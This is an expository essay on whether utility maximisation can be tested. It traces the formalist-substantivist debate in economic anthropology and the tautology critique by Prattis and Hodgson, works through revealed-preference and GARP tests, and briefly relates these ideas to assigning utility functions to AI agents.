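# Can utility maximisation be tested? The tautology critique and the preferences of AI agents

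## What the formalists claimed, and the terms of the dispute

Economic anthropology is the study of how people in different societies make a living, exchange things and decide how to use what they have. From the late 1950s to the 1970s, economic anthropologists argued over whether the theory of rational choice, which economists had developed for people who buy and sell in markets, applies to every society. Formalists held that it does, because people everywhere face scarcity and try to make the most of what they have or, in the economists' phrase, to maximise utility. Substantivists held that an economy is a way of supplying a society with what it needs, that institutions such as kinship and chiefship shape it, and that it may involve no maximising.

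The dispute was partly about facts and partly about whether facts could settle it. The second question arose because, as the anthropologist J. Iain Prattis objected, anyone can redescribe any act afterwards as maximising something.

The same question arises for AI. Researchers assign utility functions to AI agents to predict how very capable systems would behave and to measure what existing ones prefer. Whether such an assignment could turn out to be wrong depends on what a utility function is and what the researcher claims by assigning one.

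### Two meanings of "economic"

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian at Columbia University, gave the substantivists their name and their main argument in a chapter of *Trade and Market in the Early Empires* (1957), which he edited with Arensberg and Pearson. He argued that the word "economic" conflates two meanings with separate roots. The substantive meaning concerns livelihood. People depend on nature and on one another for food, shelter and other material needs, and an economy is the organised process that continually supplies these. The formal meaning concerns choice, since to economise is to choose between uses of something when there isn't enough of it for all of them.

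Polanyi considered an act rational if it suits the actor's end, whatever that end may be. Someone bent on suicide acts rationally in choosing a method that will work, and a believer in black magic who wants to die acts rationally in paying a witch doctor to arrange it. Polanyi's doubt was therefore about scarcity, and he was not accusing economists of thinking everyone greedy. He reasoned that for scarcity to force a choice, the means must be insufficient and have more than one use, and the chooser must rank at least two ends. He took these to be factual conditions that a society's members may or may not meet. Air is not usually scarce, and neither is a mother's devotion to her infant. People also choose where nothing is scarce, as when they prefer right to wrong, or take one of two equally good paths at a crossroads.

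In a market society the two meanings coincide in practice. Land, labour and goods all have prices, so people meet their needs by dividing up a limited sum of money. Polanyi and his colleagues found other patterns elsewhere. Under reciprocity, fixed partners pass goods back and forth. Under redistribution, people give goods to a central authority, such as a chief or a temple, which then distributes them. An economist's tools for analysing prices are of little use in these systems.

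It is debatable how far Polanyi meant to go. Krul (2016), in *Institutions and the Challenge of Karl Polanyi*, reads him as holding that scarcity is a result of markets rather than a precondition for them, so scarcity is not universal and the theory of choice is not universal either. Polanyi was more guarded in his 1957 chapter. He wrote that scarcity seems almost exceptional in some civilisations and "painfully general" in others, and that whether it is present is always a question of fact.

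Two of his followers did much to turn the argument into a research programme. The Memory Bank's *A short history of economic anthropology* names the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's work on the Tiv of Nigeria as the most notable substantivist fieldwork. Bohannan reported that the Tiv had no common measure for all their goods and so exchanged them in three separate spheres: one for foodstuffs, one for luxuries and one for the things they valued most. Historians have since attacked this account as factually wrong. George Dalton, an economist by training, was the polemicist of the pair and proposed that anthropologists study only non-capitalist economies.

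### Maximising anything at all

The formalists started from the economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 definition of economics as the study of choices under scarcity. The definition does not mention money or material goods, so if Robbins was right, anthropologists have no reason to limit economic analysis to markets.

Raymond Firth, a New Zealander trained in economics, had already worked in this spirit on the Polynesian island of Tikopia in the 1930s. He thought that complex social obligations did not weaken the explanatory power of rational choice, and The Memory Bank counts him as the first formalist for this reason. Hann (2021), in *One Hundred Years of Substantivist Economic Anthropology*, instead places Firth among the substantivists because he always explained notions such as "money" and "investment" through their local setting. The camps overlapped more than their polemics suggest, and Hann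 can think of nobody in recent decades who would claim full membership of either.

Robbins Burling stated the formalist position in its most general form in a 1962 article. He described society as a collection of individuals who make choices, and whose every action involves a conscious or unconscious selection among alternative means to alternative ends. On this definition, "economic" refers to an aspect of all behaviour rather than to one kind of behaviour. A mother's dealings with her child have an economic aspect, just as an employer's dealings with a wage worker do. A farmer's digging yams is no more economic than his chatting with friends, because in both cases he could have spent the time doing something else.

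So the thing a person maximises need not be money. Formalists allowed leisure, prestige, solidarity, love, power, or whatever else the person values. Burling argued that a businessman who passes up a profit for free time or good relations with other people is still maximising, because he has had to choose between money and something else he wants.

Harold Schneider took the programme furthest, in *Economic Man* (1974). Plattner's critical essay on the book, *Formal Models and Formalist Economic Anthropology* (1974), quotes Schneider's description of economic man as "a greedy fellow" who is always trying to get more of whatever he values. Schneider called value in this broad sense utility. He recommended applying economists' models to every kind of social exchange, and his examples sometimes came down to calculating whether to accept a kiss, according to a somewhat disdainful account in The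 Memory Bank.

Bronislaw Malinowski's famous evidence from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, shows how differently the two sides could read the same facts. Malinowski lived there during the First World War and found that the islanders worked hard to grow far more yams than they could eat, then gave the surplus to kin and chiefs. He concluded that "economic man" was not universal. Yet The Memory Bank finds his data "entirely consistent with the notion of individuals maximizing utility", and Hann agrees that Malinowski's islander schemes for his own satisfaction in ways any economist would recognise, once one allows for different institutions. Hann thinks the yams do contradict a narrower idea that had attracted the young Malinowski, that people everywhere get by with the least effort. Plattner mentions another explanation, from ecologists, that a people who grow enough to leave piles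 rotting after most harvests will still have enough to survive a very bad one.

### Preferences, and the numbers that represent them

"Maximising utility" has an exact meaning in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and it means less than the phrase suggests in everyday use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with preference, a comparison between options. Someone who prefers one option to another considers it more desirable or more worth choosing. The theory then relies mainly on two conditions that preferences must meet.

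Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, judging either that one is better or that they are equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent judges B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it also judges C at least as good as A.

Neither completeness nor transitivity is trivial. If the Tiv really had no common measure for yams and their most valued goods, a Tiv elder might have had no ranking between them, and completeness would fail. Transitivity may fail when a person attends to different features in different comparisons. A buyer might judge one pair of cars by speed, a second pair by safety and a third by looks, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

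A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. For any finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Such preferences let one arrange the options in a line, ties included, and number them from the bottom up. If the preferences run in a circle, no numbering works, because some option would need a number higher than itself.

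The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The table shows four ways to assign numbers to that ranking.

| Holiday | An ordinal scale | Another ordinal scale | A scale built from lotteries | That scale in other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 3 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Bangkok | 2 | 7 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Amsterdam | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Both ordinal scales are correct, and they carry the same information, which is the order. The huge gap between 7 and 100 means nothing.

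Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she has no preference between the two options. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. Bangkok is then worth 0.75 too, because she values it the same as the lottery. Multiplying every number by four and adding one gives the last column, which records the same preferences, much as Fahrenheit records the same temperatures as Celsius.

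The sum in that calculation is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … Ordinal utilities are not enough for comparing options this way, because the result depends on the scale chosen. An even-odds lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam averages 2 on the first ordinal scale, the same as Bangkok, and 49 on the second, far above Bangkok. On the scale built from lotteries it averages 0.5, below Bangkok, which reflects the traveller's preference for Bangkok over the lottery.

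Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

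"As if" means that the numbers represent an order of preference and need not exist in anyone's head. The traveller maximises utility by going to Cardiff, even if she has never heard of utility. Economists have mostly understood the theory this way. Plattner quotes Sidney Winter, who wrote in 1971 that his fellow economists almost unanimously declined to take profit maximisation as a literal account of how firms decide. The numbers also do not measure an amount of happiness that can be compared between people. Two travellers may have the same figures in the table even if one is delighted to go to Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad option.

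What the numbers represent depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement in the agent's mind, which explains her choices. Many economists instead use revealed preference, which is inferred from choices among available options. Completeness can fail on the first view, because an agent may have no judgement about how two options compare. But if preference simply is choice, and the agent has to choose, then completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

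### True by definition, or impossible to refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific claims from non-scientific ones. A falsifiable claim can be true, but it must rule out some possible observation.

A claim can be unfalsifiable in two ways. It can be a tautology, such as "Either the harvest will fail or it will not", which is true whatever the facts are. It can also be a claim like "Spirits that leave no trace decide the harvest", which is false if no such spirits exist, though no observation could show that it is false.

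"People do what they most prefer" can be a tautology, a testable claim, or neither, depending on what the speaker means by "prefer". If it means only "choose", the sentence is a tautology. If it refers to a judgement in the mind, the sentence could be false, because people might act from habit against their own judgement. If the speaker adds that the judgement may be unconscious and that the act is the only evidence of it, the sentence could still be false, but nobody could find out. A claim about the pattern of choices can be false even if "prefer" means only "choose". For example, someone who takes Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff has violated transitivity, provided her tastes stayed the same throughout.

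Some economists saw no need for tests. Frank Knight, reviewing a survey of "primitive" economics by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits in 1941, wrote that economic principles "cannot be even approximately verified". Knight argued, in a passage quoted by The Memory Bank, that economists reason from clear, abstract principles they know by intuition, and that trying to confirm those principles by collecting facts is futile. Herskovits replied that no science can be indifferent to facts.

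Formalists did sometimes test their claims against figures. The economist Benton Massell used Schneider's records of 29 homesteads among the Turu, cattle-keepers and grain farmers in East Africa, to test whether the homesteads used their resources as competitive firms would. This was a test of payoff maximisation, the pursuit of a reward that an observer can name and measure in advance, in this case grain. A competitive firm shifts its spending until the last shilling spent on each input brings the same return. Plattner reports that a shilling spent on cattle, whose manure fed the fields, yielded 0.155 shillings' worth of grain, a shilling spent on labour 0.150, and a shilling spent on land 1.95. The returns on cattle and labour were nearly equal, as the theory requires, though the labour estimate was too imprecise for this to be strong evidence. The return on land was about thirteen times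 as high. Massell attributed the difference to the price of land, which custom had fixed, and took the men's refusal to sell at that price as a further sign of their economic good sense.

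## The objection that every act can be redescribed as maximising

Massell gave readers figures to check his claim about the Turu, but formalists seldom did this. Plattner wrote that "a theory that explains everything explains nothing" and complained that most of the examples in Schneider's *Economic Man* are after-the-fact rationalisations, in which Schneider identifies something resembling an economist's concept in an ethnographic case and goes no further. Schneider did not list the conditions a situation must meet for the economists' model to apply, so readers could not tell where it would not apply.

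Plattner criticised Schneider's method, whereas J. Iain Prattis objected to the premise that people maximise utility. If Prattis was right, even the most careful formalist would never find a counterexample.

### Prattis's argument

Wikipedia's *Economic anthropology* illustrates Prattis's argument with someone who gives up money, time and even health to help others. A formalist would say that even this apparent counterexample is maximising, because she places a high value on helping and sacrifices her other goals to get more of it. What she gains may be a sense of meaning, the satisfaction of having helped, or approval from others.

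Prattis's objection to this reply runs as follows.

1. Formalists allow a person to maximise anything she values, including the welfare of others.
2. When she passes up money, they conclude that she valued something else more.
3. Their only evidence that she valued it more is that she passed up the money.
4. They could have reasoned in the same way about any other act. If she had kept the money, they would have concluded that she valued money more, and if she had stayed in bed, that she valued rest.
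5. So no act could count against the premise that people maximise utility. For the same reason, no act counts in its favour.

If she denied caring about approval, a formalist could still answer that she did not know her own motives, because Burling had accepted that people could choose their ends unconsciously.

The proposed motives imply different behaviour, though. Someone who helps for approval should help less when nobody will find out, while someone who cares how the others fare should keep helping. An anthropologist who committed to one of these motives would be making a claim that evidence could refute. But the explanation can't be tested if the anthropologist switches from approval to satisfaction whenever approval doesn't fit the facts.

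Formalists can absorb rival theories in the same way. Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, rather than comparing them all to find the best. This rule is known as satisficing. Plattner describes a computer simulation that used rules of this kind to model how one department of a large store set its prices. It predicted 88, 95 and 96 per cent of the prices in three sorts of test.

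Formalists can treat Simon's rule as a form of maximising rather than an alternative to it, because they also assume, according to Wikipedia, that people gather information only until the cost of gathering more equals the benefit. On this assumption, a manager who settles for the first acceptable price has maximised utility, once we count the effort of looking further. Unless someone measures that effort beforehand, a formalist can give this explanation whatever the manager does.

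Prattis wrote that such "post hoc reasoning back to a priori assumptions has minimal scientific value", because it is "not readily subject to falsification". The formalist sees the act first and then reasons back to something he assumed before he had any evidence. The quotation and the summary of the argument both come from Wikipedia, which dates the sentence to page 212 of a 1989 work and cites Plattner's book of that year, *Economic Anthropology*. The date is probably a mistake, because Prattis's 1982 article, *Synthesis, or a new problematic in economic anthropology* (pages 205–228), also has a page 212. Prattis was already discussing the formalists a few pages earlier in that article, since Wikipedia quotes Burling's definition of society from page 207.

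Prattis also disagreed with the substantivists. Wikipedia reports that he found their sharp distinction between "primitive" and modern economies problematic. He thought people's particular situations limit how they exchange things more than the type of economy does, and that people in all societies sometimes follow strategies that do not maximise. This last view is hard to reconcile with his objection to the formalists, because if every act counts as maximising, nobody can observe a strategy that does not. He presumably meant "maximise" more narrowly here, as maximising something like money or output. In that sense the formalists' claim is testable, and he thought it was false.

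His article's title offers a choice between a synthesis and a new "problematic", meaning a new set of questions for the field, and Prattis chose the new questions. He favoured discarding what he called the "fragmented segments of current orthodoxy" and building on the French school of historical materialism, whose members analysed economies in Marxist terms, starting from how a society organises production. He suggested joining the theory of production to "situational logic", the study of which choices make sense given a person's circumstances, so that one account could cover both individual decisions and the wider system.

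### A result that the model guarantees

The anthropologist Stephen Gudeman made a related objection about fieldwork. According to Wikipedia's summary, he argued that Western economic anthropologists will invariably find that the people they study behave rationally, because their model leads them to that result. The Iban of Borneo, for example, harvest rice with hand knives. Sickles would be faster, but the Iban worry that the spirit of the rice may flee. A formalist can add the spirit's presence to what the Iban value and conclude that they maximise utility like everyone else. This adds nothing to what the Iban told the anthropologist, and the formalist would have reached the same conclusion if they had switched to sickles.

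Gudeman wanted anthropologists to study "local models", people's own understanding of what they are doing when they make a living. In the Panamanian peasant community he described, people saw exchange among themselves as a swap of equivalents and judged a thing's value by what they had spent on producing it. Only outside merchants made a profit in dealings with the community, and the villagers did not understand how. An anthropologist content to say that villagers and merchants both maximise utility would have had no reason to notice the difference.

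Gudeman went further and considered any universal model of economic life essentially tautological, including the substantivists' and the Marxists'. This criticism would cover the French school Prattis favoured. But a universal model can still fail to fit the evidence. Massell applied one to the Turu, and the figure for land contradicted it. A model is guaranteed to fit when its user leaves open what people want and fills it in after they have acted.

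Gudeman's later work makes a claim about reasoning that could turn out to be false. In *Trade's Reason*, Gudeman (2006) asked why calculation is so dominant in societies with highly developed markets. He argued that it expands through competitive trade, as people practise impersonal exchange, and he rejected explanations based on scarcity, ideology or the influence of economic theories. People can calculate more or less in this sense, so a society with very little competitive trade and a great deal of calculation would count against his claim. A formalist who treats every choice as maximising has no such variation to explain.

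### Fitting utility to any choice

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson worked out the objection in more detail in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012), which separates utility from payoffs such as money. He considers payoff maximisation testable and false, partly because people in ultimatum games often turn down money rather than accept an unfair share. He thinks no such evidence can refute utility maximisation, because nobody can observe utility.

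He gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain and a 2 per cent chance of $1,000. The gamble has an expected value of $20, yet some people take the $10. Their choice doesn't maximise expected money, but it may maximise expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $1,000 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Taking the $10 therefore maximises expected utility if the utility of $10 is above 0.02.

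If utility rises in proportion to money, $10 has a utility of 0.01 and she should gamble. If utility rises with the square root of money, $10 has a utility of 0.1 and she should take the certain $10. Either choice maximises some utility function, and an analyst who has already seen her choice can pick a function that fits it.

The square-root curve is a standard way of representing a dislike of risk. But an analyst can also attribute extra features to the options. Hodgson points out that if someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, we can assume that the $4 option has other attractions for her. Perhaps she enjoys losing or likes to see others win.

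Defenders of utility maximisation might answer that inconsistent choices would refute it. Hodgson replies that we cannot identify an inconsistency from the choices alone. A diner might order steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on the next. She may have found the steak disappointing, or seen a television report about mad cow disease between visits. Either would have changed what she knew, so her two orders need not conflict.

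Hodgson removes an apparent cycle in the same way. Suppose an experimenter finds that someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No utility function fits this cycle. But the experimenter offered Z on two occasions, which differed at least in their timing. If we treat these as two options, Z₁ and Z₂, the person prefers Z₂ to X, X to Y, and Y to Z₁, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. We could also remove the traveller's cycle between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam by distinguishing Amsterdam in spring from Amsterdam in autumn. Deciding which differences make two options count as different is called option individuation, and an analyst who can do it without limits after seeing the choices can remove any cycle.

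Hodgson states the point generally by writing utility as U = f(X, E), where X lists the things a person consumes and E lists the conditions around her. The function f may be stable, but some part of E always changes between choices, however slightly, so she never faces the same X and E twice. If her ranking of the goods seems to reverse, the analyst can attribute the reversal to a change in E and still assume that her preferences are fixed.

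Taken strictly, this argument would make much of science untestable. No two pans of water have exactly the same surroundings, yet we can test whether water boils at 100 °C, because physicists specify beforehand that air pressure matters and the colour of the kitchen does not. Hodgson compares his argument to the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, since every test relies on further assumptions. Utility maximisation is especially vulnerable because its users have so often left E open. An economist who lists the relevant conditions before looking at any choices, and agrees to ignore all others, can no longer explain away a reversal by pointing to a small change in the surroundings.

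### Explaining a choice by a preference

Even a utility function that fits the behaviour may not explain it. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1977 to explaining behaviour "in terms of preferences, which are in turn defined only by behaviour", a passage Hodgson quotes with approval. Suppose a woman visits a sick neighbour. If we infer from the visit that she prefers visiting to staying at home, and then explain the visit by that preference, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, we would need other evidence of the preference, such as what she did last winter or what she says about it.

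Sen also complained that economists used a single ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". For the helper, rest might be in her interest, but she might think she ought to visit two neighbours and in fact visit one.

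Some defenders accept much of this. Herbert Gintis, an economist who gave up payoff maximisation but defended utility maximisation, wrote with Dirk Helbing in 2015 that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". Like the legal scholar Richard Posner before them, they took the theory in its "as if" sense, as describing how people behave and not what they intend.

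Hodgson replied to Gintis in *Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay for a collection in Gintis's honour. He remarks that the assumption of utility maximisation, which he calls "Max U", can apply to "any animal and even robots". Economists have attributed demand curves like ours to rats and treated organisms "from bacteria to bears" as if they had human-style utility functions. Hodgson thinks we can learn very little about humans in particular from an assumption this broad.

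His main example in the essay is altruism. Some economists explain generosity by supposing that the giver gets a "warm glow" from helping. Hodgson objects that altruism, as philosophers have long used the word, may leave the helper worse off overall, even counting the glow. Max U rules this out, because it assumes that no voluntary act lowers a person's utility. So its defenders have to redefine altruism so that the helper is serving herself.

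This objection works against anyone who thinks of utility as a benefit the helper receives. It is less effective against someone who uses a utility function only to record the helper's preferences. If the helper would rather her neighbour recovered, even if it leaves her less comfortable, the function assigns that outcome a higher number than the one in which she stays comfortable and the neighbour doesn't recover. It does not follow that she is selfish.

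The warm glow, by contrast, is a hypothesis about her motive, and psychologists can test it. C. Daniel Batson designed experiments to distinguish altruism from ulterior motives, and found that where people showed strong empathy, the evidence did not support self-serving explanations. As Hodgson notes, defenders of Max U can treat Batson's findings as evidence of preferences that take other people into account. The experiments therefore count against the self-serving explanation but do not test the general claim that people maximise utility.

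### Whether the claim is a tautology

According to Wikipedia, Prattis called the premise of utility maximisation tautological. Hodgson thinks "tautological" is the wrong word, because people could conceivably not be maximising anything, even though no evidence could ever show that they aren't. He accuses several writers, including Simon, of confusing tautologies with unfalsifiable claims.

Both words can be right, because people use "everyone maximises utility" to make at least three different claims.

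| Claim | Could it be false? | Could someone's choices refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function fits any record of behaviour | No | No |
| People maximise a hidden quantity | Yes | No |
| People maximise a stable function of named goods | Yes | Yes |

As a matter of logic, some utility function fits any record of choices, provided we may distinguish options as finely as we like. We treat the options on each occasion as different from those on every other occasion, then assign 1 to the option the person took and 0 to each option she passed up. No option appears twice, so the numbers can never conflict. This works for a saint, a miser or someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. A similar construction fits a utility function to any policy an AI agent might follow, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. Hodgson agrees that this claim is "trivially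 true" and doesn't object to calling it a tautology.

The claim that people maximise a hidden quantity is about what causes their behaviour. It could be false, because people might act from various drives that don't combine into one quantity. But if all we know about the quantity is that people maximise it, no choice they make can show that it doesn't exist.

Some neuroscientists have claimed that the utility function physically exists in the brain, a more specific version that is easier to test. Hodgson cites a review by Jack Vromen, who concluded that the neurological evidence is at best consistent with expected utility theory. Hodgson adds that there is no evidence of the brain computing utility. Experiments could refute a claim that specified where in the brain this happens and how the activity should change as the options change.

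Choices can refute the third claim because it limits what the analyst may add afterwards. Suppose an economist claims that a woman maximises expected utility and that her utility is a fixed function of the money she receives, but does not specify the function's shape. Suppose she takes a sure $10 over a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, and would pay a few cents to do so, which rules out indifference. Her utility for $10 must then be above 0.02, on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1.

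Suppose both chances are now halved, so that she chooses between a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 1 per cent chance of $1,000. The chance of $10 is worth half her utility for $10, which is more than 0.01, and the chance of $1,000 is worth 0.01. She must therefore choose the chance of $10 again, whatever the shape of her curve. If she switches to the chance of $1,000 reliably enough to rule out a slip, the economist was wrong.

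He might reply that a person who turns down a sure $10 and then wins nothing will feel regret, and that the second pair of gambles has no sure thing to regret turning down. This may well be true, but regret was not one of the goods he named. He has replaced his original claim with a new one, which needs its own test.

Formalists made all three kinds of claim. Burling's claim that every choice is economic is close to a definition, so Prattis's word fits it. Schneider's greedy fellow has a psychology that real people may lack, and Hodgson's "unfalsifiable" fits that claim better. Massell specified that the good being maximised was grain, so his claim could be shown to be false.

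Hodgson accepts that an unfalsifiable claim can be useful. Scientists rely on some, such as the principle that every event has a cause, and he allows that a utility function can be a convenient shortcut in a model. He objects when economists credit the general assumption of utility maximisation with successes that depend on extra assumptions. Gary Becker, for example, claimed that standard rationality assumptions yield testable predictions about human behaviour. Hodgson answers that all of these predictions rely on something Becker added. His complaint is fair, and it implies that a test should target the added assumptions, because they are the part that observation can refute.

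Hodgson thinks critics of rational choice theory weakened their own case by failing to see that no evidence could refute the general theory. In the 1970s, development economists argued over whether peasants were rational. The critics gave examples of peasants behaving irrationally, but the rational choice theorists seemed to win because they could always adjust their models to fit. In Hodgson's view, both sides should have admitted that the theory was irrefutable and then argued about how much it explained in particular circumstances. Before anyone looked at the evidence from a village, the critics could also have asked the theorists to name the goods its peasants were supposed to be maximising.

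## The defence that utility maximisation can be tested

Economists have offered two defences against the charge that utility maximisation is empty. Some concede that nobody can test the general assumption, and ask critics to judge it by the specific models built on it. Others state in advance which options a person faces and what she wants more of, then look for choices that no utility function could fit.

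### A framework judged by its models

Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions are realistic. In a passage that the website Evonomics reprints, he imagined predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player makes rapid calculations from formulas. Players don't do this, but Friedman thought the predictions would still be good, because someone who could not reach essentially the same result by other means would not be an expert. He likewise argued that firms behave as if they were working out how to maximise their expected returns, and that competition tends to remove those that do not.

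Schneider borrowed this argument for anthropology, which Plattner thought was a mistake. Plattner agreed with the economist Paul Samuelson that an unrealistic assumption may help to start a model but is a weakness in any theory that aims to explain reality. Plattner also thought the appeal to competition was limited, because competition can favour efficient firms only if they keep their habits from year to year, and those habits may lead a firm to respond badly when conditions change. A firm could therefore appear to maximise in a stable market but not after a new tax.

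Plattner's best evidence against Friedman came from a simulation by Hugh Gladwin. Gladwin wrote a program in which imaginary buyers chose houses by strict priorities. They rejected any house above their price limit, however good its location or appearance. He then analysed the purchases as if he did not know how the program worked, using a standard model in which buyers trade price against location and appearance to reach a high overall utility. The model fitted the data even though the buyers made no such trade-offs. Gladwin pointed out that such an error may stay hidden until circumstances change. For instance, if the price of every well-located house rose above the limit, the model would predict that some buyers would pay more for the location, but none of Gladwin's buyers would.

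Plattner suspected that Massell's model of the Turu had a similar fault. The model assumes a market in which anyone can obtain labour from anyone else, but the labour on a Turu homestead came from wives, and men could not marry as freely as firms hire workers. The model also takes as given the length of a working day and the rate of interest, which are among the things an anthropologist would like to explain.

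Gary Becker used the framework more strictly than Schneider did. According to Hodgson, Becker treated each person as having one fixed set of underlying preferences and attributed changes in her tastes to what she had learned. This rules out a formalist's easiest excuse, that the person came to want something else. An economist who follows Becker has to explain a change in behaviour by a change in prices, income or information, and other people can check whether that change took place.

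### Boland's argument that criticism is futile

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that it is futile to criticise the maximisation hypothesis, and he restated the argument in *The principles of economics* (1992). A single black swan refutes "All swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. One sighting proves "There is a black swan somewhere", but no search, however long, refutes it. Boland took the hypothesis to be "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize", which combines the two forms. We cannot prove it, because we cannot examine every decision-maker. We cannot refute it either, because even if someone seems to maximise nothing, a critic would have to rule out everything that person might be maximising.

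Boland, like Hodgson after him, denied that the hypothesis is a tautology and thought it might well be false. Economists do not question it because it defines their research programme, in which they try to find a maximising explanation for whatever they observe. He advised critics to build a model without maximisation and see whether it fits the data better than a maximising one. The department-store simulation that used Simon's rules was such a model. Armen Alchian had made a related point in 1965, in a passage that Boland quotes in *The Foundations of Economic Method*. Alchian warned against discarding a theory that explains a wide class of observations in favour of new theories made to fit only the cases where it fails.

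But Boland's logic has a gap. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, offer a claim with the same form: for every person who grows up outside a clinical environment, some air pollutant breathed in the first year of life causes complete baldness by the age of twenty-five. A single thirty-year-old who grew up outside a clinical environment and still has hair would refute this claim, without anyone having to examine all the pollutants.

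Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, makes the same objection using utility as the example. Suppose we claim that every consumer has one utility function that fits all her choices. No function fits someone whose preferences run in a circle, as in the traveller's cycle between three cities. A single circle of choices therefore rules out every possible function, so nobody has to check them one by one.

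Mongin also discusses an example from Herbert Simon. Suppose a scientist measures two quantities, x and y, many times. The claim "there is a number k such that y = kx in every observation" is risky, because two observations with different ratios would refute it. The claim "in every observation there is a number k such that y = kx" is nearly empty, because k may change each time. Utility maximisation is like the first claim if one function has to fit all of a person's choices, and like the second if the analyst may use a new function for each choice. In 1992 Boland accepted, citing Mongin, that the hypothesis may become refutable once economists specify properties of the function, such as transitivity.

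### What two weeks of shopping can refute

Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study rational choice without observing utility, by comparing what people buy with what else they could have afforded. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, she reveals that she finds the first at least as good. If the other bundle is cheaper and she always likes having more, she reveals that she prefers the first, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and added something to it.

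Suppose a shopper has 8 to spend each week on packets of tea and coffee.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 tea | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 coffee | 8 | 4 |

In week 1 she chose 4 teas when she could have had 1 tea and 5 coffees for 7. If her utility rises with quantity, the option she passed up is better than 4 coffees alone, so 4 teas must have a higher utility than 4 coffees. In week 2 she chose 4 coffees when she could have had 5 teas and 1 coffee for 7. The option she passed up this time is better than 4 teas alone, so 4 coffees must have a higher utility than 4 teas. No stable utility function that rises with quantity can satisfy both requirements.

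The assumption that the shopper prefers more to less is essential to the test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without it, any record of purchases fits a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, because every choice maximises a constant utility function.

A contradiction may involve more than two purchases. Economists test for such contradictions with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. The bundle x₁, bought at prices p₁, is revealed preferred to x₂ if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, and strictly so if the first cost is greater. Purchases violate GARP if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to some last bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to x₁.

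A maximiser who prefers more to less must satisfy GARP, because otherwise some bundle would have a higher utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous utility function that rises with quantity fits all of it. So if a record satisfies GARP, nothing else in it can show that the shopper isn't maximising such a function.

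Afriat's proof turns the question into a set of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The record fits if and only if we can find a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t. We can read λ as how much the shopper values a little more money. The tea and coffee record requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 4λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

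The tester needs to specify the options, but does not need to know why the shopper wants tea. Bruce Caldwell objected that the maximisation hypothesis is untestable because it does not specify what people maximise, and that one might as well suppose they maximise "glitch". Dasgupta and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because anyone whose choices fit some ranking of the options is a maximiser, whether the ranking is by glitch or by happiness.

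An analyst who wants to save the hypothesis can therefore redefine the options. Suppose he counts tea in week 1 and tea in week 2 as different goods, and does the same for coffee, making four goods in all. The shopper could not then have bought either week's bundle in the other week. He can assign her a utility of 3 for each packet of week-1 tea or week-2 coffee, and 1 for each packet of week-1 coffee or week-2 tea. In week 1, tea gives her 1.5 units of utility per unit of money and coffee gives her 1, so she spends everything on tea. In week 2 the figures are reversed, so she spends everything on coffee. This utility function rises with quantity, and both purchases maximise it.

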